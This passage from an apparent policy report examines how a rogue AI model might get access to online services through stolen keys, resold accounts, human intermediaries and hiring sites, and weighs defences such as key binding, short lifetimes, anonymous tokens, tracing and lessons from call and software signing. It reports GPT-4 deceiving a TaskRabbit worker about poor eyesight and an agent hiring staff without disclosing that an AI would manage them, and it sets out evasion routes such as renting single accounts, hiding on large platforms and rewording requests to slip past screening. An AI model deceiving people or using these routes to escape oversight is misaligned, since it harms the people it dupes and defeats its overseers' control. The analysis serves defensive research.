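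Whether binding the tokens to keys would have protected Drift's customers depends on where Salesloft kept the keys. If they had been in the same cloud system as the tokens, the intruder could probably have taken both. If they had been in hardware that signs requests but never releases the key, the intruder could have used them only while working inside Drift's systems. Salesloft was best placed to notice that activity and would at least have had a chance to see it.

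Binding is still uncommon on the web. Okta notes that Chrome has supported the browser version on Windows since March 2026, but that each website also has to adopt it. Google's earlier attempt to protect browser data, using encryption introduced in 2024, delayed infostealer developers only briefly.

### A year or an hour

Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential, even when it remains a bearer credential. If a thief copies a key at a random moment in its life, a key valid for a year has six months left on average, while a key that the owner's program automatically replaces every hour has 30 minutes left.

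| | Valid for a year | Valid for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average time left at the theft | 182.5 days | 30 minutes |
| The same, if the owner cancels the key ten days after the theft | 9.9 days | 30 minutes |
| Chance that it still works 10 minutes after the theft | over 99.9% | 83% |
| Chance that it still works 2 days after the theft | 99.5% | 0% |

On average, a stolen year-long key gives the thief 8,760 times as long to use it as a stolen one-hour key. If the owner cancels it ten days after the theft, the ratio falls to about 470, so a watchful owner can make up for a good part of the key's long lifetime, but far from all of it.

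The effect on supply is even more striking. Suppose that 130,000 working AI keys leak each year, about a tenth of GitGuardian's count. If they all last a year, around 65,000 leaked keys are usable at any given moment. If they last an hour, around seven are. A rogue model searching old public files would find almost nothing that worked. (Many real keys never expire, so today's stock is probably larger than the first figure implies.)

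A thief who is ready to use a key as soon as it arrives gains much more from an hour-long key. The export from Cloudflare took about three minutes, and a stolen hour-long key has at least three minutes left 95% of the time. Criminals are often slower. Cohen and Fogel found that the resale operation tested exposed AI servers two to eight hours after public scans had listed them. An hour-long key would have expired by then, though an AI model could presumably act faster.

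Under OAuth, a program gets new short-lived tokens by exchanging a longer-lived refresh token. Okta points out that malware can steal refresh tokens too, and a thief who has one can keep renewing access. Short lifetimes therefore work best when the refresh token is bound to a private key.

### Narrow permissions, revocation and confirmation

A stolen key can do only what its owner was allowed to do with it. A key that can read one folder, spend $20 a month or connect only from the owner's office is much less useful to a thief than an unrestricted one. Such limits reduce the harm from each successful attempt (h in the gain formula), though they don't prevent theft. A limit on network addresses can also stop the attempt itself. Salesloft published the addresses from which Drift normally connected and told its partners to treat a successful login from anywhere else as suspect. Customers that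 had enforced such a list beforehand might well have kept the intruder out. Address limits suit a service that runs on fixed servers but are much less suitable for an agent on someone's phone.

Automatic revocation deals with keys that leak in public. A scanner finds the key, identifies the company that issued it from its format and alerts that company, which cancels it without waiting for the owner. If this happened within minutes, GitGuardian's 64% would fall sharply. But the scanner can't tell whom to alert about a password or custom token with no recognisable format, and cancelling a key without warning can disrupt legitimate services that rely on it, such as a hospital's booking system. Automatic revocation also can't help with leaks that nobody sees, such as a private sale of infostealer data. Once a key has been cancelled, an intruder can't use it. On 9 August the Drift intruder tried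 a Cloudflare token of unknown origin, but it was already invalid.

Fresh confirmation is meant to limit what can be done with a stolen session. A signed-in visitor can browse the site, but before a payment, a change of address or a large download, the site asks the account owner to approve the action, preferably on another device. A rogue model with a copied session can then read the customer's order history but can't place an order. The weakness is that owners can be tricked. The FBI describes criminals who persuade people to hand over the codes used for such approvals, so the request should show what the owner is approving, not just ask for six digits. If requests are too frequent, people will learn to approve them without reading, and using an agent will become much less convenient.

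### When the owner's machine is compromised

All these measures have trouble with an intruder who uses the credential on the owner's computer instead of copying it. Malware there can send requests from the right device and address, signed with the private key. If the owner is already signed in, it can act within the live session. A short credential lifetime doesn't help because the computer keeps renewing the credential while the intruder is there.

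Confirmation on a separate device still works in this situation, as do spending limits and narrow permissions. But confirmation requires a person, and many machines run unattended. GitGuardian studied 6,943 machines compromised by Shai-Hulud 2, the malware behind the 33,185 secrets mentioned above, and found that 59% were automated servers that build and test software. A program on such a server would be of little use if it had to wait for someone's approval.

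If the rogue model is the owner's own agent, it is in this position without having to break in. The damage then depends on how much the owner allowed the agent to do, and on whether the service or the owner notices that it has started doing something else.

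## Rented platform access and human intermediaries

The owner of a stolen key can notice an odd bill and cancel the key. When a rogue model rents an account or pays a person to act for it, no victim reports a loss or asks the service to revoke access. The account is valid, because someone opened it for this purpose or its holder agreed to share it, and the bills get paid. The platform or the site may still notice odd behaviour, but the person who knows most about the arrangement usually earns money from it and so has a reason not to report it.

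### Resold access to Claude

Anthropic does not sell commercial access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies got access anyway through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

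The three companies accessed Claude through resellers. These resellers keep many accounts with Anthropic and with cloud platforms that offer Claude, and replace any that are banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the AI companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the companies' activity harder to detect. A ban on unattested agents would not have stopped this traffic, because it appeared to Anthropic to come from registered customers.

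Rules about identity and location evidently did not stop buyers who were willing to pay a middleman. The rules may have made access more expensive and less reliable, but they do not seem to have hindered MiniMax much. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. For a buyer this determined, q in the gain formula is probably close to 1.

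The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, so many of them may have looked unremarkable on their own. Comparing them showed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. Most of these clues came from the size of the operation, so a rogue model that used one rented account for a few hundred varied requests would leave far fewer.

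All of this comes from Anthropic, the affected company, which competes with the three firms and used the disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, treats the charges as allegations and notes that the online reaction was sceptical and Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit. Anthropic can presumably count the accounts it found fairly accurately, but outsiders have more trouble checking who was behind them, and nobody knows how many accounts it missed.

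The buyers were also firms, with staff, bank accounts and plenty of time. A rogue model might have none of these, but it would need much less access. Buying from a reseller might even suit a model better than opening its own account. The reseller has already handled sign-up, where models struggled in *RepliBench* and at Hugging Face, so the model only has to pay.

### Laptops in American homes

The best evidence on human intermediaries comes from North Korean workers who pose as Americans to get remote IT jobs. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper keeps it switched on and lets the worker control it from abroad. The employer therefore sees its own laptop at the expected address with the right login.

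The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* covers a group managed from New Jersey. A second announcement from the department, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, covers separate cases in New York and Nashville. Courts sentenced all four men in 2026.

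| | New Jersey group | New York | Nashville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers deceived | More than 100 | More than 64 | At least 4 |
| Money the jobs brought in | More than $5 million | More than $943,000 | More than $250,000 |
| Paid to American helpers | Nearly $700,000, among six | $89,000, to one | $15,100, to one |
| Period | About 2021 to October 2024 | June 2020 to August 2024 | July 2022 to August 2023 |

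The helpers were cheap, with fees of roughly 14%, 9% and 6% of what the jobs brought in. The man in Nashville earned less than $1,200 a month. The New York figure leaves out anything other people in the scheme received. Another American who ran a "laptop farm" at home charged $176,850, according to Fortune (2025).

Two of the schemes lasted more than three years and the third about 13 months. These periods do not show how long any one employer took to notice, since some may have dismissed a worker much earlier. The Nashville scheme ended when the FBI searched the helper's home. The New Jersey scheme ended in October 2024, the month federal agents searched eight places and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. These figures exclude undiscovered schemes, some of which may have lasted longer.

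Most of the names on the job applications were stolen. The New Jersey group used the identities of at least 80 Americans, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes a man who sold stolen identities that got North Korean workers into 40 companies. The American helpers mainly lent their homes, companies and bank accounts. The people whose identities were stolen could have noticed something wrong. In Nashville, for example, the wages went on the tax record of the man whose identity the conspirators had stolen. That clue would not have existed if a helper had taken the job in his own name.

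No AI model was behind these jobs, as far as anyone knows. But a model that can do software work could take the North Korean worker's place, and the wages would cover the helper's fee. The model would then have an employee's access to the company's systems. One overseas worker in the New Jersey case opened a defence contractor's export-controlled files over more than two months. A ban on unattested agents would not help the employer, because the employer issued the helper's laptop and trusts it.

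### What a verified account costs

Many online services text a code to a phone number before opening an account. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards receive these codes for a fee. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, presented in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), tracks their prices across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

In the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Prices also differed by platform, averaging $0.12 worldwide for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

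When the researchers tried to buy verification for fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another. At 21%, a buyer needs nearly five attempts per account on average. Much of the difference comes from whether a provider uses virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block, or physical SIM cards, which look like an ordinary customer's.

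These prices could matter a little for an operation as large as the one Anthropic described. One phone check for each of 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,200 at the American average and $118,000 at the Japanese one, though Anthropic does not explain which checks the accounts had passed. For a rogue model that needs a single account, the difference would hardly matter. Rules in one country also have limited reach. After Russia banned registrations by third parties, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications, but those based in Russia kept selling verifications for other countries.

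Text-message verification is a weak check, but sellers also advertise accounts that have supposedly passed stricter ones. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes advertisements for TikTok accounts that had supposedly cleared China's real-name registration, and for Google advertising accounts with a high trust rating. These advertisements do not prove that the accounts work or that the sellers will deliver them.

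### Do AI agents really hire people?

In 2023 OpenAI reported a test in which GPT-4, with an experimenter's help, got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. That test is now mainly of historical interest, since agents can use hiring sites themselves. At least one such site, RentAHuman, opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could post paid tasks for people.

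*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of the site's listings two weeks after its launch. A third had come through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, but some accounts posted listings less than a minute apart, which suggests automation. The site showed only 37 listings as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker being hired.

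Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many requesters take the work and never pay. One of them followed an Instagram page for a task and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. That was a single attempt, and a requester might also close a listing because no suitable person applied. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter also earned nothing.

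Some completed tasks were close to publicity stunts. In March, a content creator released a lobster into the sea and filmed it for a bot that had offered $270. Futurism reports that the bot's handlers say they paid him, that he says they didn't, and that the affair was not strictly automated. In October, someone held up a sign in Budapest for two hours for $70. The sign said that an AI had hired its holder, but *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that the client was a Hungarian artist trying out the site. Another person earned €9 for walking in circles outside Porto's city hall, and the listing did not explain why. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents.

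The largest count gives a similar result. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that requesters had cancelled 531 of them. Of the 779 that described a real task, only 72 (9%) were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and these came from 20 names. But the labels are unreliable. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, every listing that came through a software channel and had a third-party agent or key behind it was labelled "human". Agents may therefore have posted more than 9% of the tasks, but nobody has shown that they did.

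A better example of an agent hiring people is Luna, an AI agent that the start-up Andon Labs put in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to a company post quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. It also hired two shop workers without telling them up front in their interviews that an AI would be their boss (SFist, 2026). Andon Labs formally employs and pays the workers, and steps in when necessary. A café the company runs in Sweden passed an inspection by the labour authorities (Fortune, 2026).

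A rogue model would have no company to sign contracts or correct its mistakes, but the painters apparently needed only a phone call and a payment. The model would not need a special marketplace such as RentAHuman, and it could still use ordinary ones if RentAHuman introduced screening.

Some evidence also suggests that people will apply for work that might be useful to a rogue model. Eight of the listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample were for opening accounts in bulk, and four were for standing in for another person professionally, for example in job interviews. A request for new email accounts at $15 each drew 87 applications, and an offer of $150 for each verified account at a financial platform drew 35. The applicants may not have known what the accounts were for, and it is unclear whether anyone delivered them.

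### One abusive customer among 10,000

Suppose 10,000 customers of one agent platform use the same online shop. Each honest customer brings the shop $5 of profit a month, and one customer is a rogue model that costs it $8,000 a month. The platform signs every request in the same way, so the shop, like the bank in Cloudflare's Ezra example, can only block all 10,000 customers or none. Blocking them would lose the shop about $50,000 of profit a month to prevent $8,000 of harm, so it will sensibly tolerate the abuse.

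Whether the shop should block the platform depends on the platform's size. If only 1,000 of the shop's customers used the platform, blocking it would cost about $5,000 and would be worthwhile. A rogue model is therefore safer on a large platform, where it can do more damage before blocking becomes worthwhile for any site.

The platform could add a stable identifier for each customer to its signed requests, so that the shop could block customer 4,182 and keep the other 9,999. But the rogue model can open another account with a new identifier. If the shop takes three days to notice the abuse and the model takes one day to return, the model is active for three days in every four, and the harm falls only from $8,000 to $6,000 a month. If sign-up checks keep the model out for 12 days each time, it is active for three days in every 15, and the harm falls to $1,600. An identifier therefore reduces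 harm much more on a platform that makes new accounts hard to get.

### Checking customers

Platforms can ask for identity documents, confirm that a business exists, or delay full access until a customer has some history. Anthropic responded to the distillation campaigns by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. These routes often exist for people who would struggle to meet ordinary requirements, so stricter checks will probably turn away some honest applicants.

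Identity checks also don't stop a person who passes with real documents and then hands over the login. Five of the RentAHuman listings asked people to sign up through referral links at cryptocurrency and financial platforms and pass their identity checks, for about $3 to $5 each. The listings may not have found takers, but they suggest some requesters expected a verified identity to be very cheap.

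Hiring sites can also screen the tasks that people post. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to detect things like requests to open accounts or to move the conversation to another service. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. However, they tested the rules on the same listings they had already studied. The rules would probably do worse against a poster trying to avoid them, since a capable model could reword its request.

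### Limiting a customer without tracking them

A platform could reduce the tracking risk of stable identifiers by giving each customer a different one at each site. A shop could still recognise and block a returning customer, but it could not match that customer's identifier with another site's records. It could still build a history of what the customer did there.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) argues against identifying individual users through Web Bot Auth at all, and proposes giving each customer a limited number of anonymous tokens instead. In Privacy Pass, an existing system of this kind, the process works as follows:

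1. The customer logs in to the agent platform, which allows them a fixed number of tokens, such as 100 an hour.
2. The customer's software generates a random number for each token and disguises it. An issuer signs the disguised number without learning what it is.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. The site accepts the token if the signature is genuine and nobody has used that number before.

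The site can thus limit how often each customer visits without knowing which customer it is. The platform has a reason to enforce the limit, because an issuer may stop trusting a platform it sees handing out too many tokens. Apple has given its users limited batches of similar tokens since 2022. Mozilla (2026) regards these as evidence that such limits work, but objects that Apple's version requires the manufacturer to control the user's device.

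A limit works well against harm that depends on volume, such as guessing passwords, but is much less useful when one request is enough, as with a fraudulent order. The site also cannot cancel Privacy Pass tokens after issue, so an abuser can keep using any that remain. In one newer design, the site issues a replacement credential after every use, and it could presumably refuse to replace an abuser's.

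In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a draft system that supports limits on each client's requests. They acknowledge that, because the bots are anonymous, a site cannot use the system to block a particular bot or audit what that bot has done. They leave that work to the organisation that vets the bots. This is a real sacrifice for a site worried about rogue models, since it must trust the platform to block an individual customer.

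### Making platforms and helpers pay

A platform might police its customers more carefully if it had to compensate the sites they harm. In the example, the platform would then bear the $8,000 a month instead of the shop, and only the platform can find the abusive customer. It would have a reason to spend money on prevention even if no single site would block it.

A reseller can escape liability by closing down or operating from a country where the shop cannot sue it. The shop would also have to prove that the harm came through that platform. A cautious platform might turn away small or unusual customers whose risk it can't judge. Limiting damages might reduce that effect, but it would also weaken the platform's incentive to prevent harm.

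Human helpers already face criminal penalties. The men in the New York and Nashville cases each received 18 months in prison, and the New Jersey defendants received 108 and 92 months. The prospect of 18 months in prison for $15,100 in fees might deter people who know that they are breaking the law, but it won't deter someone who believes the job is legitimate.

### Connecting the traces

Platforms can also pool what they learn about abuse. Anthropic now shares technical signs of distillation campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. This kind of sharing would help most against a model that moves from platform to platform. But a false report could lock an honest customer out of every participating platform at once, so a shared system would need a way to appeal.

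A site may also need to find out which account is behind an agent. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose tracing the account through the company that hosts the agent's model. An authorised investigator places a distinctive phrase, such as an unusual reference number, in text that the agent will read. The agent passes the text to its model, so the phrase appears in the host's logs. The investigator then gives the host the phrase and a narrow time window, and the host looks up the account.

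Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the agent's operator does not try to evade it. If the operator rewrites incoming text, the researchers replace the phrase with features the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject and page layout, and argue that removing these would also make the agent worse at its job. The method could have helped Hugging Face trace the July attack to OpenAI. It would not find a model that had copied itself to its own computers, because there would be no host with logs to search. With resold access, the search would lead to the reseller's account, and investigators would still need the reseller's records.

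Platforms can also check payments for the same card or wallet behind supposedly unrelated customers. Shared payment methods helped expose DeepSeek's accounts. Tracing the money after the harm works less well. In the New Jersey case, investigators seized 29 financial accounts that held tens of thousands of dollars, under 2% of the more than $5 million the scheme had generated. Much of the rest had already gone overseas. A rogue model that rents one account for a few dollars would leave only a small payment to trace.

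## What happened when phone calls and software had to be signed

American phone carriers, like agent platforms, are best placed to know their customers but also earn money from them. The law has required carriers to sign calls since 2021, so there are several years of evidence on how abusers respond to a signing rule. Software signing has a longer but patchier record.

### How carriers sign calls

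A caller can make a false number appear on the recipient's phone. This is called spoofing, and scammers use it to pass for a bank or a neighbour. STIR/SHAKEN, the North American system for preventing it, has the carrier where a call starts attach a signature containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US telecoms regulator, gives the meaning of the grades:

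- **A:** the carrier can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **B:** the carrier can identify its customer but has not verified the link to the number.
- **C:** the carrier can't vouch for either, typically because the call came from abroad.

The recipient's carrier checks the signature, then uses the grade and other evidence to decide whether to deliver the call, label it as likely spam or block it. As with Web Bot Auth, a valid signature doesn't show what the sender wants. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) notes that the system cannot determine whether a call is part of a scam.

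The FCC (2020) required carriers to sign and check calls on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. Many small carriers had until mid-2022 or mid-2023, and carriers that bring in foreign calls had until June 2023. The rule has covered nearly all carriers since the end of 2023, but many calls still pass through older equipment that it doesn't cover. In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived signed, up from 44.4% in December 2025, and 33.8% had an A-level attestation (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* and *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*). The August figures come from hundreds of carriers that buy TransNexus' software.

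Carriers may still deliver unsigned calls, so the signing requirement is not default-deny. In May 2026 the FCC proposed forbidding carriers from accepting unsigned calls on internet-based networks, which would be much closer to default-deny. The FCC already applies default-deny to the carriers themselves, since a carrier may accept calls only from other carriers that have filed a plan against illegal robocalls in a public database. The database had 10,872 filings in April 2026.

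### Did abuse fall?

Americans have received between 50 and 55 billion robocalls (automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice) in each of the past five years, according to YouMail figures in Briefly's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. That total includes legal calls, such as a pharmacy's reminder that a prescription is ready. Bercu (2025), who runs the industry group that traces illegal calls, also used YouMail's data and told Congress that scam robocalls were about 50% below their peak. Scam calls peaked in March 2021, so they had started to fall before the first signing deadline three months later. Measuring from a peak also tends to make any decline look larger.

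Complaints to the regulator are more informative because they separate spoofing from other problems. These figures come from the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller* (2025):

| Subject of complaint | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive caller ID | 53,763 | 57,075 | 39,744 | 31,594 | 29,180 |
| Robocalls, autodialled calls and junk faxes | 38,657 | 46,189 | 39,436 | 31,042 | 33,137 |
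| Sales calls to people on the Do Not Call list | 92,043 | 97,677 | 70,753 | 57,917 | 73,028 |

From 2021 to 2024, complaints about deceptive caller ID fell by 49%, while complaints in the other two categories fell by 28% and 25%. Signing targets deceptive caller ID, so the larger drop there is decent evidence that it helped. In 2024, complaints in the other two categories rose while those about caller ID kept falling, as one would expect if some callers had switched from faking numbers to using ones they were entitled to use. However, the categories overlap, because one complaint can count in several, and people may have grown tired of complaining.

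Other defences arrived in the same period. Carriers had to answer tracing requests, file their plans against robocalls and block calls from numbers that never make outgoing calls, while phone companies and app makers improved their spam filters. The Congressional Research Service says signing has been credited with a drop of about 11% in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but its effect on total robocalls is hard to pinpoint.

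Some of the abuse may have moved to text messages, which the signing rule doesn't cover. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. By 2025 they were the most common way for impostors to contact victims, and reported losses from impostor fraud as a whole exceeded $3.5 billion. But texting might have grown just as fast without the rule, and the growth figures compare a yearly average with a single December.

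### How bad calls get good signatures

An A grade is some evidence that a call is not a robocall. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-graded calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of B-graded calls, 7.8% of C-graded calls and 3.2% of all calls. Combined with the share of calls at each grade, these rates suggest that a little over 40% of robocalls arrived signed and about 17% had an A grade.

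The share is much higher among calls known to be illegal. The FCC cites Numeracle's figure that 48% of them had an A, though Numeracle sells caller-identity services and so benefits if the current system looks weak. The FCC also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B, although a call from a spoofed number can't correctly receive an A.

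The main weakness is that carriers grade their own customers' calls, and they earn more when those customers make more calls. Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, a political consultant sent voters calls in a clone of Joe Biden's voice that had cost $150. The carrier Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of these calls an A, although they showed somebody else's number. Lingo had accepted its customer's word that it had a right to the numbers it used, so nobody had to break the cryptography or steal a key.

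Small carriers seem to be especially careless. Transaction Network Services, which analyses calls for carriers, looked at calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Certain large carriers had given an A, the highest attestation level, to about 8% of their calls from such numbers, while smaller carriers had given it to 57% of theirs.

An abuser can also set up a carrier. The smallest carriers pay $450 a year to take part in the signing system, according to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs it. The FCC describes carriers with hardly any staff that run on rented servers, sign up customers online and use virtual offices. Traces of suspicious calls in 2025 turned up an average of 30 or more previously unseen carriers a month, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. Some filings in the FCC's database used the stolen identities of real companies.

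Callers can also get spoofed numbers signed through hacked accounts. Of about 75 traces in 2025 that found an A attestation on a spoofed number, about 45 led to a hacked calling platform. A rogue model might try to launder its actions through an agent platform in the same way. In 2024, carriers blamed a customer's compromised system or account in about 7% of completed traces, according to Industry Traceback Group (2025), the group Bercu runs. A carrier with a bad customer has some reason to make that excuse, so the true share could be lower.

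Seventy-five is small for a group that ran about 5,000 traces in 2024. Many abusers probably don't need a false A, because they can rent a real number and get a correct A. The FCC (2025) says robocallers have got around signing and tracing by using internet phone companies with access to numbers. The tracing group also traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes, devices that place calls through many ordinary mobile SIM cards. A ban on unattested agents would have the same trouble with a rogue model that pays for its own platform account.

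In the phone system, trusted traffic does get less scrutiny, partly by design. The Congressional Research Service explains that calls with full attestation (an A) are more likely to get through, while others are more likely to be blocked or labelled as spam. An undeserved A can therefore make a scam call less likely to be blocked or labelled than if it had no signature, which means a lower d in the gain formula.

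One remedy is to judge the signer as well as the grade. TransNexus lists the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they sign. These carriers gave an A to 71% of their calls in August 2026, and TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* puts the figure for such carriers a year earlier at 89.4%. An A from one of them is worth very little, and a receiving carrier that keeps records on signers can discount it. A website could judge agent platforms the same way.

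### Tracing and removing carriers

To trace a call without a signature, investigators ask the carrier that delivered it who passed it on, then repeat the question with each earlier carrier until they reach the start. The average trace took 4.9 steps in 2024. A signature names the carrier that signed, so investigators can often skip most of the steps. The Industry Traceback Group reports that the carrier where the call started had signed it in 55% of the 2024 traces, and TransNexus puts the 2025 figure at 65%.

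STI-GA says that signatures make tracing faster, which is plausible, but it runs the system and gives no figure for the time saved. Since January 2024, carriers have also had to answer tracing requests within 24 hours, which would have sped up tracing anyway. Signatures can also mislead investigators. In about 1,000 traces in 2025, the A or B attestation came from a carrier further along the route, which would not normally know the caller.

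Tracing a call identifies the carrier, which then has to deal with its customer. In 2024 the carrier warned or cut off the caller in 69% of completed traces, down from 84% the year before. A warning is a weak response to a fraudster, and these figures don't separate warnings from cutoffs.

About half of call traces ended abroad in 2020, but fewer than 10% did in 2025. Foreign scammers may be finding it harder to get calls into the country. They may also be registering American companies, which would lower the foreign share because the figures rely on where carriers say they are. Either way, investigators are now more likely to trace a call to a company in their own jurisdiction, though that company may be a shell.

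Removal has been much less effective than tracing. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 carriers to correct their filings in its database or explain why it should not remove them. A carrier without a filing is not supposed to sign calls, so STI-GA checked the resulting removals against its own list and found 52 possible matches. By the end of 2025 only seven carriers had lost the right to sign as a result. Some carriers had quickly filed again, and others had a second filing under the name of an owner or affiliate. More than 550 new carriers joined the signing system that year.

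STI-GA says it moved cautiously to avoid removing anyone by mistake. The concern is fair, because a carrier that loses its signing rights can't sign for its honest customers either. But in 2025 STI-GA withdrew signing rights from 99 carriers that hadn't paid their fees and 99 that hadn't supplied the revenue data used to set fees. The FCC says that STI-GA has never permanently removed a carrier for bad signatures on its own initiative, although it has acted after FCC enforcement and has pressed some carriers to correct their practices.

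A few carriers seem to be responsible for most of the illegal calls. In one company's sample, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of them. Removing those carriers might help a lot if they couldn't return under new names.

Fines have not been much of a substitute. The FCC reports that neither it nor the Attorney General collected any penalties for illegal robocalls in 2024. The Justice Department obtained a $10 million penalty that year against a company that facilitated billions of illegal robocalls, but suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it.

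In December 2025 the regulator told Congress that the system authenticates caller ID effectively when carriers implement it as designed. Five months later it wrote that many bad carriers remain, and it blamed improper grades mainly on vague rules about what a carrier must do to justify a grade. It now wants carriers to investigate the companies that send them calls, and it has asked whether ten working days is enough time for STI-GA to act on evidence of wrongdoing. A separate proposal would set a minimum fine of $2,500 per call for carriers that fail to vet their customers, according to Mondaq's *Robocall Enforcement Continues Shift Upstream*.

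The FCC has also become more willing to cut companies off. On 13 November 2026 it gave all other carriers two days to stop taking calls from eight that had ignored tracing requests, as Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports. Six days later it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to American phone numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

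### Signed software

Code signing puts a publisher's name on a program. The publisher proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues it a certificate, and signs the program with a private key. Windows can then check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. Since the 64-bit version of Windows Vista in 2007, Microsoft has required signatures on drivers, which have deep access to the machine. Ordinary programs can run unsigned, but Windows warns users about unfamiliar ones.

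Kim, Kwon and Dumitraş (2017), in *Certified Malware*, studied 325 malicious programs that carried signatures. Of these, 189 had valid signatures, made with 111 different certificates. Only 27 of the certificates had been revoked by the time of the study. Some attackers had stolen a real developer's private key. Others had applied for certificates in the name of companies that don't make software, which were unlikely to notice because they had no certificates of their own.

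The other 136 programs had broken signatures, but even a broken signature could help an attacker. When Kim and colleagues copied genuine signatures onto known malware, the copied signatures were invalid, yet at least 34 antivirus products missed samples they would otherwise have caught. As with phone calls, appearing to be signed led to somewhat less scrutiny.

A market in certificates soon developed. Recorded Future, a security company, reported in 2018 that sellers charged $299 for a basic certificate and $1,599 for one issued after stricter identity checks. In *Issued for Abuse* (2018), Kozák, Kwon and colleagues found that by 2017 malware authors were more likely to buy certificates from underground sellers than to steal them or apply for them directly. The stricter checks raised the price about fivefold, but it was still small for a gang that expected to earn thousands from each infected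 company.

Since June 2023, certificate authorities have had to ensure that software publishers keep their private keys in secure hardware. This should make keys much harder to copy, but it doesn't stop someone from obtaining a certificate under a false identity. In March 2025 the news site BleepingComputer reported that criminals were signing malware through Microsoft's cloud signing service. The service's certificates last three days, but a signature with a trusted timestamp stays valid after the certificate expires unless someone revokes the certificate. In October 2025 Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates that a ransomware group had used to sign fake installers for Microsoft Teams.

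These studies and cases cover only signed malware, so they don't show whether signing reduced malware overall. Windows' built-in defences also improved over the same years. The evidence does show that some abuse moved to signed software and that a trade grew up to support it. Signatures helped defenders because once they knew a certificate was bad, they could find and block other files signed with it. They helped less in catching the offender, because a stolen or fraudulent certificate carries the victim's name.

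### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

Signing phone calls mainly stopped callers from claiming a particular false identity, but an unattested agent may claim no identity at all. The fall in caller ID complaints is therefore better evidence that signing can stop agents from impersonating well-known operators than that refusing unsigned agents would be worthwhile. If the FCC goes ahead and forbids carriers from accepting unsigned calls, the results will be a much closer test of a ban on unattested agents.

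Carriers and agent platforms handle too many signed calls or requests to examine each one, so they rely on patterns and complaints. Robocallers produce plenty of both, because they need to reach thousands of people to find a few victims. Even so, the tracing group follows up only a sample of suspicious calls. A rogue model that placed one fraudulent order or read one confidential file might never prompt a trace, so signatures would probably help find rogue models less often than they help find robocallers.

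Vetting is easier when there are fewer parties to vet. The FCC gives this as a reason why it would ask more of carriers than of callers, since it has 10,872 carriers on file and the country has 471 million phone connections. Cloudflare's directory of verified bots has only about 800 entries, so Cloudflare could check them more closely than the phone system does its carriers. But the carriers' record suggests that vetting the companies on a list is not enough if those companies don't vet their own customers.

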